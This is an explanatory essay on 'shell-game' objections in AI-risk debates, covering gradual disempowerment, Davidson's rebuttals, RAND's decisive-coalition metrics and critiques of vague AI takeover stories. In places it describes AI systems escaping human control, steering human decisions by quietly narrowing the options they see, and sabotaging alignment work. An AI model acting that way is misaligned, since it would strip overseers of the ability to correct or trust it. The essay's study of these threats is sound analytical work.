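# Shell-game objections to AI risk arguments, and why concrete stories of unlikely events are hard to write

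## What is a shell-game objection, and where does the term come from?

A shell-game objection is a reply to a warning about artificial intelligence that never deals with the hard part of the problem because it always assigns that part to some other person, institution or component. For example, someone worries that AI will take away most people's income, and a friend answers that governments will redistribute the wealth. When asked why governments would keep doing that, the friend says voters will insist on it. If voters lose their leverage, the friend says, the economy will have to give people a stake. Each answer may be sensible, but the friend has not yet explained how the problem gets solved.

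The name comes from a street swindle in which an operator puts a small ball under one of three shells or cups, slides them around and takes bets on where it is. A skilled operator palms the ball, so the player who lifts a shell finds nothing and assumes the ball is under another. In debates about AI, a *shell game* is an exchange in which people always say the hard part of a problem is somewhere other than the part being examined. A *shell-game charge* is the accusation that someone is arguing this way.

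Most of these debates concern *existential risk*, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. *Alignment* is the task of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned.

### The wheel that turns itself

In November 2022 the alignment writer TsviBT finished a short post called "Shell Games", which applied the term to plans for building safe AI. Much of the post is an imagined cross-examination about Bhāskara's wheel, a medieval design for a perpetual-motion machine. Weighted bars around the rim extend outward on the side going down and fold inward on the side going up. A weight turns a wheel harder the further it sits from the axle, so the descending side seems certain to keep the wheel turning forever.

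A sceptic asks what lifts the weights on the rising side. The inventor answers that the weights on the falling side do, since they reach further out. Asked what makes them reach out, he says the wheel's momentum carries each one into a vertical bar, which flips it over. The sceptic notes that flipping a weight uses up some of the wheel's motion, so the inventor changes the design to let the weights slide out sideways, which takes almost no effort. But they also have to come back in. The inventor proposes pushing them in at the bottom, where that means lifting them, which takes work. He then proposes waiting until the slider is level, but by then the wheel has already had to raise the weight on its long arm. Finally, he adds a ramp to lift the weights, and the sceptic points out that the ramp pushes back on the wheel.

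Elementary physics rules out the machine without any of these details. A weight of mass *m* that falls through a height *h* releases energy *mgh*, where *g* is the strength of gravity, and lifting it back through the same height takes *mgh*. After a full turn every weight is back where it started, so gravity has contributed *mgh* − *mgh* = 0 net energy, whatever route the weight took. The inventor can keep changing which part is supposed to supply the missing work, from the pivot to the slider to the ramp, but a critic who knows this rule knows that work is missing somewhere, even before finding out where.

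TsviBT thought that some plans for aligning an artificial general intelligence, or AGI (a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people), invited the same cross-examination. The post puts these questions to any such plan, here in paraphrase:

- What smarter-than-human work is the system supposed to do, and which of its parts do that work, and when?
- At what point does it gain the new understanding that the work requires?
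- By what process does its thinking come to have large effects on the world?
- What determines the direction of those effects, and where did that come from?
- How much do human operators have to judge for themselves, and how much of the plan's safety rests on their judging well?

The post works through two of these. On large effects, a designer may say that each component is too weak to do much, but that the assembled system will transform the world. Both claims can be true, since a brain can do far more than any single neuron. But then the weakness of the parts is no reason to trust the whole. Somewhere in the combined system there is now an ability to have large effects on the world, and the designer needs to understand that ability in some detail before saying what the system will aim at.

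In the other worked example, a designer can shift new understanding between a system's training and its later use. Suppose the designer argues that the system will behave well because training taught it to use what it understands in ways people like. If the system develops new ideas during use, as it meets new problems, then the designer is also assuming that these ideas won't change its aims, which is a larger claim than the one about training. If the understanding came during training, then the training process somehow produced it without access to the situations in which the system would later need it. A process that can do that may not be as harmless and inert as the designer assumed.

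In the comments, TsviBT confirmed that certain defences of HCH, a scheme associated with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, were a real target. In HCH, a person answers a hard question by handing pieces of it to simulated copies of themselves, each of whom can hand smaller pieces to further copies. Each participant does only a little ordinary human thinking, but the whole is supposed to be extremely capable. TsviBT had heard these defences from people other than Christiano, and did not claim to be able to state Christiano's own view properly.

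The post also says that a plan may be sound even if nobody can give fixed answers to the questions, a caveat that later users of the phrase tend to leave out. For example, a building can stay up even though different beams bear the load depending on where people put the furniture. An engineer asked which beam holds the roof would have to say that it varies, and that answer wouldn't be evasive.

### When a critic may ask for the missing step

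The analogy with the wheel depends on a conservation law, and TsviBT conceded in the comments that the post had not made clear what the corresponding law for AI would be. This seems to be the main weakness of the charge in its original form. If no such law requires the difficulty to turn up somewhere, each answer in a shifting series might simply be correct.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2026), in *Cat-Belling Problems*, an essay mostly drafted in 2021, explained why the demand is so strong in the physical case. He recalled an inventor on a 1990s mailing list whose spaceship drive was supposed to produce thrust without throwing anything out behind it. Masses ran around the inside of a ring, speeding up at the top and slowing down at the bottom, so that they pressed harder on one side. Readers objected that the forces needed to speed up and slow down the masses would exactly cancel the gain. The inventor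 said he knew that and had designed secret "compensators", with a spreadsheet to prove they worked.

Yudkowsky argues that nobody needs to see the spreadsheet. Every interaction in known physics conserves momentum, so a machine made only of known interactions can't change total momentum, and a calculation that shows otherwise contains a mistake. This argument wouldn't rule out a machine in the same way if its inventor claimed to have found new physics and offered a working prototype. The title refers to Aesop's fable in which the mice agree to hang a bell on the cat and an old mouse asks who will do it. Yudkowsky concludes that many plans contain one step so hard that progress on all the others is useless without it, and that people's attention tends to drift away from that step.

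His AI example is "debate", a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of human judges, so that the judges can reach correct conclusions about questions too hard for them to answer alone. Averaging many judgments can cancel out random errors, but it does not help if the judges share a bias. Yudkowsky pressed Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, to say what property the judges must have that coin flips lack, other than freedom from bias. By Yudkowsky's account, Irving called it a good question and said he might have to answer later. One reader, who did not favor debate as a method, thought the objection did not count specially against it because every available plan shares the difficulty. Even if humans do the alignment research themselves, they will disagree, and somebody fallible will have to decide between them.

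Other readers of Yudkowsky's essay took up the question TsviBT had left open. One held that critics may ask which step breaks an invariant, meaning something that no permitted step changes, only if they can name the invariant. Another thought this too narrow, because the second law of thermodynamics is not a conservation law, yet it still makes sense to ask the builder of an impossible engine where the entropy goes down. A third observed that the rule in the fable (a mouse that comes near the cat gets eaten) only summarizes painful experience, so it does not rule out a trap that puts the bell on the cat with no mouse present.

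Claims about AI and society look much more like the rule about the cat than like the conservation of momentum. They summarise experience, sometimes a great deal of it, and they have exceptions. A critic who makes the shell-game charge in this field can therefore fairly ask where the hard part happens, but can't conclude that it is impossible just because the answer keeps changing. Yudkowsky himself warns against demanding too simple an answer. He imagines a prosecutor of evolutionary theory who demands to know which monkey gave birth to a non-monkey, and who dismisses any mention of many small changes as an evasion.

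### From machines to institutions

In February 2025 the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit borrowed the term, crediting TsviBT, and applied it to arguments about whole societies. He and several colleagues had recently published a paper on *gradual disempowerment*, the argument that people lose influence over the economy, state and culture step by step as AI makes them unnecessary, without any AI seizing power. In a year and a half of conversations about this argument, he had kept hearing the same sequence of replies. When he described how automation could strip people of economic power, his listeners said the state would handle redistribution. When he explained why a state that no longer depends on its citizens' work and taxes might stop responding to them, his listeners pointed to cultural values and democratic institutions. When he said that culture could also drift away from human interests,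 they suggested that economics or governance might solve the problem.

Kulveit granted that each reply was reasonable, since states do regulate economies and culture does influence states. But he objected that the falling need for human beings affects all of these systems at once, so shifting the burden from one to the next puts more strain on the last.

Kulveit later used the term somewhat differently from TsviBT. TsviBT was writing about the designer of a single machine, who ought to know how its parts fit together. In Kulveit's version, the players are often specialists, each with good tools for understanding one institution and a vaguer confidence in the others. A commenter under his post compared the result to the bystander effect, in which each witness to an accident assumes someone else will call for help. Such a group can overlook the problem even when no member is evasive or mistaken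 about their own subject.

The post is weak evidence that people respond this way. Kulveit called it a subjective account of his own conversations, although he and his coauthors had sometimes noticed similar patterns when they compared notes. Several readers offered more mundane explanations for the paper's reception, saying that people have little time and that many hear a short summary, find it unlikely and move on. That may well be why people pay little attention, but it doesn't affect the logical point. Whether "the state will handle it" is an adequate answer depends on what the state would do, regardless of why the speaker says it.

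### The request for a concrete story

One reader suspected that people neglect gradual disempowerment because it seems vague next to other dangers, and he wanted its proponents to work through example trajectories in as much detail as possible. If someone objected that the state would cope, he wanted them to think through what the state might look like in five years, and if the objection was that democracy would prevent the trouble, what cheap mental labour does to a democracy. He liked the paper but found its examples small and local, each illustrating a single abstract argument. He wanted an ambitious and partly arbitrary picture of how everything might play out together.

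He was asking for a *scenario*, a detailed account of one possible sequence of events that specifies the kinds of actors involved and the order of steps. This remedy is appealing because a scenario's author has to say what the finance ministry does in a particular year, whereas a general discussion can refer to "the state" without explaining who acts or how.

Another commenter agreed that a few concrete stories might show why "these shell game objections" are wrong, but said they are hard to write because each specific case is quite unlikely when uncertainty is very high. He linked to his own attempt, put the probability of anything even roughly similar at 0.1%, admitted that the story sounded closer to science fiction than to reality, and invited others to write a better one.

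Two ideas from probability theory explain his predicament. The *conditional probability* of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability of B on the assumption that A happens. The *conjunction rule* states that two things happening together can never be more probable than either of them alone. The rule follows from the formula for a pair of events:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A)

The second factor is at most 1, so adding an event to a story can lower its probability or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. The details that make a scenario worth examining also make it improbable. The commenter's figure is a stronger claim, because he applied it to anything even roughly like his story, not only to the exact version he wrote. But it is not an estimate of the chance that people lose their influence over the future by any route, including the many that look nothing like his.

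### A charge that runs in two directions

The same accusation applies to people who give warnings, as well as those who offer reassurance, when they leave out the step by which the danger is supposed to arise. Aegeus, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, raised this objection to a story of AI takeoff, the period in which AI systems rapidly become far more capable. Aegeus did not expect a complete explanation, but wanted at least one intermediate step before the AI could "reformat reality at will", and complained of having seen authors pull this trick three times.

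People who write warnings about AI reply that if they publish one way an AI could escape human control, readers will resolve not to fall for that method and miss the general point that there are others they haven't thought of. Aegeus had heard this argument and didn't like it. It has some force, because nobody can be expected to predict every move of a system smarter than they are. But if we accepted it, nobody who warned of any danger would have to explain how the harm would happen, which is the same exemption the inventor of the wheel wanted for his ramp.

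Shell-game objections to reassurances and to warnings need separate tests. Someone who says that the state will protect people has to show that it would still be able and willing to do so after the change that caused the worry. A warning that AI will take control has to explain how the system would get from what it can do to the power it is supposed to gain. A bad reason for calm does not make disaster likely, and a warning that skips a step may still concern a real danger that its author has described badly.

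## Does pointing to another institution answer the worry about gradual disempowerment?

Whether people can rely on the state, or any other institution, depends on what that institution would be like once AI did most of its work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) tried to work this out for the economy, the state and culture in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that all three have treated people tolerably well partly because none could run without people, and that AI would remove this reason for all three at about the same time.

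### Why institutions look after people they need

The argument starts from the claim that large social systems now serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees it. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. People also steer them without trying, because firms depend on workers, governments depend on taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas depend on human minds to hold them and pass them on. If AI can do all this more cheaply, one reason these systems serve people well disappears. Deliberate control weakens too, since a strike has no force if nobody wants the strikers' work. Where a system already rewards something that is bad for people, AI will pursue the reward more effectively. A decline in one system can also make the others worse, until people can no longer command resources or affect what happens. Kulveit and colleagues count that as an existential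 catastrophe, because people might be unable to secure even their own survival.

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI systems faithfully serve the people or groups who run them, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in January 2026. Competition would still push firms and governments to replace people. For example, once machines operate more safely than surgeons, a hospital that keeps using human surgeons because its managers prefer them is risking its patients' lives.

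Many economists doubt that people would lose their wages. The theory of comparative advantage says that someone who is worse than a machine at everything can still earn something by doing what they are least bad at, because the machine is more valuable doing something else. Duvenaud accepts this in principle, but thinks the trouble of employing people could exceed what they produce. For example, employers wouldn't want to hire twelve-year-olds at a dollar an hour even if it were legal. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that machines might eventually do the work for less than it costs to feed a person, in which case people could still find work but couldn't live on the wages.

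The argument about the state is that it depends on its people for money and obedience. A government that taxes wages has a reason to keep its people educated, healthy and employed, and one that relies on human soldiers and police has to avoid giving orders they would refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, which live mainly on income from oil or other natural resources and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. The comparison only partly supports the argument, because Norway found its oil after it had become a stable democracy and has stayed one. But Norwegians also kept working, paying taxes and serving in the army, so Norway doesn't show what happens when a state stops needing its people for anything.

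The claim about culture is less familiar. Customs spread from person to person, so a custom that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex and did not last. Prosperity has already weakened this check. AI could weaken it much further, because AI systems could produce most of what people read and watch and could pass ideas to each other. An idea could then spread widely without benefiting its human followers.

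### Following the replies round

The first reply Kulveit kept hearing was that the state would redistribute. It would have to tax the owners of AI and pay people who have little to offer in return, year after year. Duvenaud expects this to change politics. If a government payment is someone's only income, the only way to get richer is to persuade the government to pay their group more, so many citizens would become something like full-time activists. The constant pressure would give governments a motive to shut citizens out of their decisions. Countries that kept their people involved might also fall behind rivals that did not.

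But rich countries already support many people who do no paid work. One reader of Kulveit's post on shell games asked why this had not already gone wrong, if usefulness matters so much. Another answered that people who work care about relatives who can't. That seems right, and it means that affection and moral norms do protect people who are of no economic use. But so far they have done so only in countries where the people who feel the affection are also the workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

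The next reply is that democracy and culture will hold the state to its duties. Elections give citizens formal power, but a government that ignored an election today would also face strikes and soldiers who might refuse to obey. Duvenaud gave the example of a coup in which someone announces on the radio that he is the new president. People can telephone soldiers they know and ask whether it is true. If the army consists of robots controlled by a few administrators, there is nobody to telephone, and the plotters don't have to win anyone over. The values that lead people to defend elections can also change. Whoever decides how a popular chatbot frames a controversy has some influence over what its users come to see as normal.

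The remaining hope is that consumers or regulators will correct a culture that has gone wrong. Consumers can refuse to pay for things that harm them, but only if they have money, and by this point in the conversation their money comes from the state or from property that the state protects. Regulators work for the government, whose responsiveness was already in doubt two replies earlier.

Institutions do support one another, so this circle is not in itself a fallacy. Tom Davidson, a researcher who also studies AI-assisted coups, raised this point in the discussion under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), his rough notes on the paper. He asked why the economy, the state and culture wouldn't keep one another in decent shape if they all start that way and reinforce one another. The answer depends on how much pressure a single change would put on all three at once.

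### What a common cause does to separate safeguards

Suppose that three safeguards stand between people and a permanent loss of influence: an income of their own, a responsive state, and a culture that values them. Suppose also that each has a 10% chance of failing. (These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.) If the failures are independent, the chance that all three happen is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

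Now add a *common cause*, one change that weakens all the safeguards together. Say that it has a 10% chance of happening and that, if it does, each safeguard fails 80% of the time. To keep each safeguard's average failure rate at 10%, its failure rate *q* in the remaining cases has to satisfy

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × *q* = 0.1

which gives *q* ≈ 0.022. Assume that the failures are otherwise independent, both when the common cause happens and when it doesn't. The chance that all three safeguards fail is then

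0.1 × 0.8³ + 0.9 × 0.022³ ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

That is about fifty times the earlier figure, even though a specialist who examined any one safeguard would find it exactly as reliable as before. The result depends heavily on how much damage the common cause does:

| Failure rate of each safeguard if the common cause happens | Chance that three safeguards all fail | Chance that four all fail |
|---|---|---|
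| 10% (no effect) | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 0.08% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 5.1% | 4.1% |

The last column shows the effect of naming one more institution. A fourth safeguard cuts the risk by 90% if the failures are independent, but by only about 20% if the common cause raises each failure rate to 80%.

Past experience may not show which row applies, because the more dangerous arrangement produces fewer visible failures. With three independent safeguards, at least one fails about 27% of the time, compared with about 16% under the strongest common cause in the table. The calculation also leaves out how institutions affect each other. One institution's failure can put extra strain on the others, as Kulveit warned, but a healthy institution can also repair a failing one, as when a government rescues the banks.

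"Another institution will handle it" is therefore a fallacy when the speaker assumes that institution will keep working as well as it does now, even though the change under discussion would weaken it too. The reply is sound if the institution has some source of strength that the change would not affect. Whether it has one is a factual question about each institution, which Davidson mostly tries to answer in his objections to the paper.

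### Davidson's objections

On the economy, Davidson points out that people can lose their wages and still have an income. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and could have AI invest their capital. If AI systems do earn wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, since companies can quickly build more computing hardware. The systems would then have nothing left to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people. Davidson also sees no competitive reason for AI to own anything, because a person can let an AI make as much money as possible without supervision and still own the proceeds.

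He expects people who keep their money to keep their influence over culture too, because they would still be the buyers even if AI produced most of the content. Some would fall for addictive or manipulative products, as some do now, but they would visibly do badly and lose status and wealth. Others would copy the people who had chosen better.

Davidson agrees that states might neglect their citizens if they no longer needed their labour. But he does not see how gradual disempowerment would then reach the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies. These few dozen people have strong selfish reasons not to lose control. If alignment is solved, truthful AI advisers could warn them in time. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. In the worst case, he suggests, they could stay in a bunker while their AI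 delegates competed, then take control of the winnings.

He concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misalignment or end with a few people holding power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. However, he found his own attempt to write such a scenario more convincing than he had expected.

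Davidson has further doubts. He thinks it might be a serious mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, given how selfish and incompetent people can be. He compares human decision-making in a world with such AI to letting a ten-year-old make the big decisions. He also thinks that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, with AI to help them, whereas by the time a coup or an AI takeover is apparent, it may be too late.

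Davidson's remaining doubt is whether AI would stay somewhat misaligned for years without seeking power, as the most distinctive version of the threat requires. He allows that it could, but does not expect it, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment during those years. If they were aligned enough to make progress, they would probably fix the problem. If they made no progress, they might be sabotaging the work, which is the familiar danger of power-seeking AI. They might instead have no motive to help, but Davidson thinks people would probably notice this, because the systems would not be trying to hide it.

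### What the paper's authors answered

Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly about what "aligned" means. In his reply under the notes, Kulveit says the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment don't need misalignment if "aligned" means that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He agrees that the threat depends on misalignment if the word means that AI carries out the considered wishes of humanity as a whole. The disagreement isn't only about the word, because Davidson answered that even on the first definition he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

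Kulveit's main economic point was that capital income and taxes on AI both rely on a state that enforces property rights and collects the money, so both increase dependence on the state. Davidson asked why this dependence would be any greater than today, when property already depends entirely on the state. A commenter replied on Kulveit's behalf that someone who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, while a pensioner who loses a pension might. This seems to be the strongest reply in the exchange, because people who lose their wages would also lose their means of recovering if another source of support fails.

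The same commenter also noted that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, so ordinary savers could miss most of the new wealth. A different reader replied that AI systems would face the same barrier. If so, the point favours Davidson, because the gains would go to well-connected humans.

Kulveit also doubted that formal ownership would keep its meaning. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but monarchs once had a great deal of say over that revenue and now have almost none. A reader objected that kings did not give up their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later British monarchs gave up what remained with those examples in mind, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. Duvenaud's example of the English aristocracy is better. Before the Industrial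 Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but by his account they mostly missed out on the new wealth.

On culture, Kulveit argued that Davidson was treating people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely forms them. He claimed that anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan, by people with almost no money, influence right-wing American discussion on Twitter and even Elon Musk's opinions. Davidson replied that people would still control culture because they would own the AI systems that produce it. But the owners might well be shareholders of companies that compete for clicks, and today's owners of such companies don't seem to have any useful control over the resulting culture.

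The authors were less persuasive about the few people at the top. Kulveit expects government AI to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice this and change the AI's goals, but got no full answer. Another coauthor suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that keeps them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then lets their AI do as it pleases. Rivals would have to accept similar bargains to keep up. That is possible, but it requires nearly all leaders to choose it.

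Duvenaud puts more weight on collective action. He calls good advice from aligned AI the biggest reason for hope, but says that people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as before the First World War. Online video is a smaller example. Viewers regret the hours they spend on clickbait, and its makers know what they are making, but any maker who switches to long educational videos loses views. Giving each of them a loyal AI adviser would not change that incentive. Governments may also refuse to let citizens have fully loyal AI, since it could help them organise against the government. Duvenaud expects both better coordination and declining human influence as AI advances, and he does not know which will happen first. He admits he has no "slam-dunk story" in which people fail to keep even a small share of the wealth.

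Davidson's objections are therefore strong against the claim that everyone would lose power, because he identifies who would act, what they would own and why they would care. The objections are much less reassuring for someone who owns no capital and has no leadership role. That person would depend on taxes and redistribution by a state that no longer needs them, and Davidson accepts that such a state might neglect them.

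### Measuring who still decides

It would help if people could observe a loss of influence before it was complete. In the RAND Corporation report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to do so using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if its members can settle the group's choice whenever they agree. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if removing any one member would stop it being decisive. The proposed metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them.

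For example, a committee of five that decides by majority vote has ten minimal decisive coalitions, one for each possible group of three members. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten groups is entirely human. If they take three, the remaining humans can't decide anything without an AI system's vote, and the AI systems can decide everything on their own.

Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement, and distinguish it from disenfranchisement, in which people drop out of decisions. They also describe agenda control, in which AI systems shape the options that reach the human deciders. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux called this the most subtle of the mechanisms, because people would not know about the options the AI had left out. All five committee members could be human and still have lost control. Counting the voters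 would not reveal this, so anyone who relies on elections as a safeguard has to address the possibility.

The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A small junta would fit that description as well as a group of AI systems would, so an observer also has to check who the members are. Davidson draws the same distinction, between concentrated power and the disempowerment of everyone. Boudreaux gave RAND several reasons why people might not recover from the end state: the AI systems would have to choose to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly.

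The model is a way of measuring and provides no evidence that the end state is likely, but it makes some reassurances testable. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. Someone who thinks democratic institutions will hold could state in advance what figures they expect.

### Why many readers never get this far

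Kulveit thought that people tend to flinch from the argument and let their attention drift to a more familiar AI danger or some detail of the economics. A commenter who had published similar work offered the simpler explanation that such papers take a lot of effort to evaluate. Many people now have a grand theory of what AI will do to civilisation, most of these theories are poor, and a reader can't pick out the good ones without spending time on them. He predicted that arguments 50% better would attract few extra readers, but a strong recommendation from someone prestigious would attract many.

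Another commenter protested that the paper's introduction takes no more than ten minutes to read. Someone replied that ten minutes is a lot for a person who comes across a hundred semi-interesting links a day, and that even a reader who knew the authors and the related work had spent twenty or thirty minutes on the paper and hadn't found it trivial. Neither side had data. But if the main obstacle is the time and effort of reading, a person who says "the state will handle it" may only be saving effort. In that case, asking them a short, specific question is more useful than accusing them of evasion.

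### What an answer has to supply

An answer that does not merely move the problem has to name a mechanism: who acts, with what power, and when. It also has to give a reason why the mechanism would still work after the common cause had done its damage, when nobody needed most people's labour, taxes or military service. (Someone can also deny the common cause, by showing that people will remain necessary after all, but then the argument is about that.)

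Davidson sketches a proposal that comes much closer to an answer than "the state will redistribute." The state would use taxes on AI to give everyone some money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People's incomes would then no longer depend on a new political decision every year, which protects them if the government grows indifferent and stops paying. But the government could still decide to take the capital back, so a defender of the scheme has to say who would stop it.

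Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for democratic government, military applications and critical infrastructure. For example, a rule that no army may act without the consent of many human soldiers would preserve one reason governments have had to listen to people. But the rule would survive competition only if rival countries accepted the same limit and there was some way to check that they had.

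Timing matters for both proposals. Davidson may be right that people will understand a gradual problem better once it has begun. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, ordinary citizens would by then have less power to act on what they had learned. A safeguard has a better chance if citizens set it up while governments still need them than if they have to demand it afterwards.

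## Do the warnings themselves move the problem about?

People who warn about AI can also keep moving the hard part of their argument. In a typical exchange, a sceptic asks how exactly an advanced AI would kill everyone or push people out of power. Someone offers a story, perhaps about nanobots, an engineered plague or a nuclear missile launch. The sceptic finds a weak step in it, such as who would have built the nanobots. The person who offered the story then replies that the sceptic is missing the point, because the story was only an illustration and a clever enough AI would find some other way.

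Critics of this habit have a practical complaint as well as a logical one. They argue that some ways of killing everyone must be easier than others, and that if an engineered plague is among the easiest, people could work on preventing one now. But nobody can rank the dangers while asking "how exactly?" is treated as foolish.

Those who give the warnings have a reason for answering this way. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of opinion, describes their position. They think nobody can predict exactly what would happen once a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, had escaped human control, but they expect the outcome to be incompatible with human life. Whether this is an evasion depends on what supports that expectation.

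### Losing to a grandmaster

The usual defence is an analogy with chess. An amateur who plays the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen can't predict which moves will beat him but can be confident of losing.

Chess ratings show why that confidence is justified. In the Elo rating system, a win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. A player whose opponent has a rating *D* points higher can expect an average score per game of

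*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

If *D* is 400, the weaker player can expect about 0.09 points per game. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) puts the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000. With that gap, the weaker player can expect one point in 100,000 games.

The formula can be used without knowing any moves, but it requires a value for *D*, which comes from the players' past results. No AI has a record of taking control of a civilisation. Existing tests measure how well AI systems do different tasks, such as writing code or proving theorems. Skill at those tasks may well carry over, but someone has to argue that it does. Defining a superintelligence as a system that would defeat humanity assumes a value for *D* without giving evidence for it.

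The analogy also assumes a contest like chess, where both sides start with the same pieces and the amateur can't bring in allies or confiscate his opponent's queen. If Carlsen had to start without a queen, we could no longer predict the winner from the ratings alone. Grace points out that AI systems might start with many such disadvantages, since they might not own property, vote, receive wages or have anyone's trust. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes a similar complaint about Go and Diplomacy, games designed to reward one kind of strategic reasoning. He argues that power in the real world comes more from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate.

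But an open board can also help the stronger player, who may find moves the weaker one didn't know were possible. So the differences between chess and the world are a reason to be less certain of defeat, but they don't show that people would win.

Another defence is that any guess about a weapon nobody has invented is almost certainly wrong, so naming one only makes the story less likely. This is a good answer to someone who demands a blueprint, but a sceptic can ask for much less. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) deliberately describes no methods of attack, yet it still breaks a catastrophe into steps. Something dangerous has to begin, affect the real world and spread. People then have to fail to stop it, and finally fail to survive or recover. Each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one is not evidence for the whole sequence. Someone who gives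 a warning can therefore say which safeguard would fail, and why, without guessing at the weapon.

### Moving between the AI and the people around it

Suppose a sceptic asks how an AI would get control of an army. One answer is that generals would hand it over. If he asks why they would be so foolish, the answer is that rival armies would be doing the same. If he asks why the rivals couldn't agree to stop, he may hear that the AI would be clever enough to prevent an agreement. The explanation has returned to the AI, and he still doesn't know how it got influence over the generals. Davidson, who thinks gradual disempowerment mostly reduces to misalignment or to a few people holding power, is partly asking those who give the warning to settle on one culprit.

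Real disasters often have several causes, though, so an explanation with more than one isn't automatically evasive. Sienicki and Sienicki separate misaligned AI, harmful human use, failures within organisations and competitive pressure to deploy AI. These can interact, but they have different causes and may need different safeguards. For example, a hospital might have the legal right and the physical means to switch off an AI system but no workable way to treat its patients without it. That account makes clear what the machine and its users each contribute. A warning is less convincing when it combines the cunning AI of one story with the careless humans of another and gives no reason to expect both at once.

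A different criticism is that talk of what "the AI" will do takes responsibility away from companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter's language about "powerful digital minds" wrongly attributes agency to AI systems, and that the builders are accountable. They wanted attention on harms that were already happening, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power. They also argued that the race to build larger systems was not inevitable, since companies were choosing to run it for profit.

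*Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* makes a similar criticism of OpenAI, calling its conduct in pursuit of a good score on a hacking test negligent. The essay compares that conduct to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation challenge. It suggests that people at the company probably told themselves the risk was excusable because they thought the test was a milestone toward superintelligence.

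This criticism doesn't apply to every warning. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than give it to their owners. But he also blames "a handful of powerful corporations rolling the dice with all our future", in a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025). Someone can hold a company responsible and still fear what it builds, just as a court can hold a factory's owners liable for an explosion while accepting that the chemicals were explosive. Gebru and her colleagues give good reasons to name the companies, but those reasons don't show whether the companies could control a much more capable system.

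To find out where an argument places the danger, Grace replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout. Corporations pursue goals, those goals differ from what people want, and a large corporation can do far more than any individual. Yet most people don't expect corporations to destroy humanity. A defender can answer that corporations consist of people, or that they are less intelligent or less single-minded than a future AI would be. The argument then depends on those differences, so the defender has to state them and give evidence for them.

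### Moving between "could" and "will"

Some critics accuse those who warn about AI of a *motte-and-bailey*, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that AI will probably kill or disempower everyone. The modest claim is that advanced AI could be dangerous, which needs little evidence and could also be said of human cloning or contact with aliens. Someone who defends the bold claim with a technical argument about how AI training works, and then says the argument never mattered because anything smarter than us is worrying, has retreated to the modest claim.

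One reply is that good evidence doesn't have to be technical. A villager warned of a flood doesn't need to understand hydrodynamics, but he would want to know how sure the messenger is about where the water is coming from, and whether his own house is on a hill. Similarly, broad evidence can support a bold claim as long as it bears on how likely the disaster is.

Grace tried to find out how much the usual evidence supports. She divides the basic case for existential risk into the claims that superhuman AI systems will tend to be goal-directed, that their goals will be very bad for people, and that they will be able to take control. She finds that each claim depends on a quantity nobody has measured. For example, showing that AI systems will have slightly different values from ours is not enough, because humans differ in their values too. The case depends on how large a difference would be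 disastrous. The total amount of AI thinking also matters. She guesses that AI systems only a little more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann couldn't take over the world, but that systems with the combined ability of a million modern civilisations probably could.

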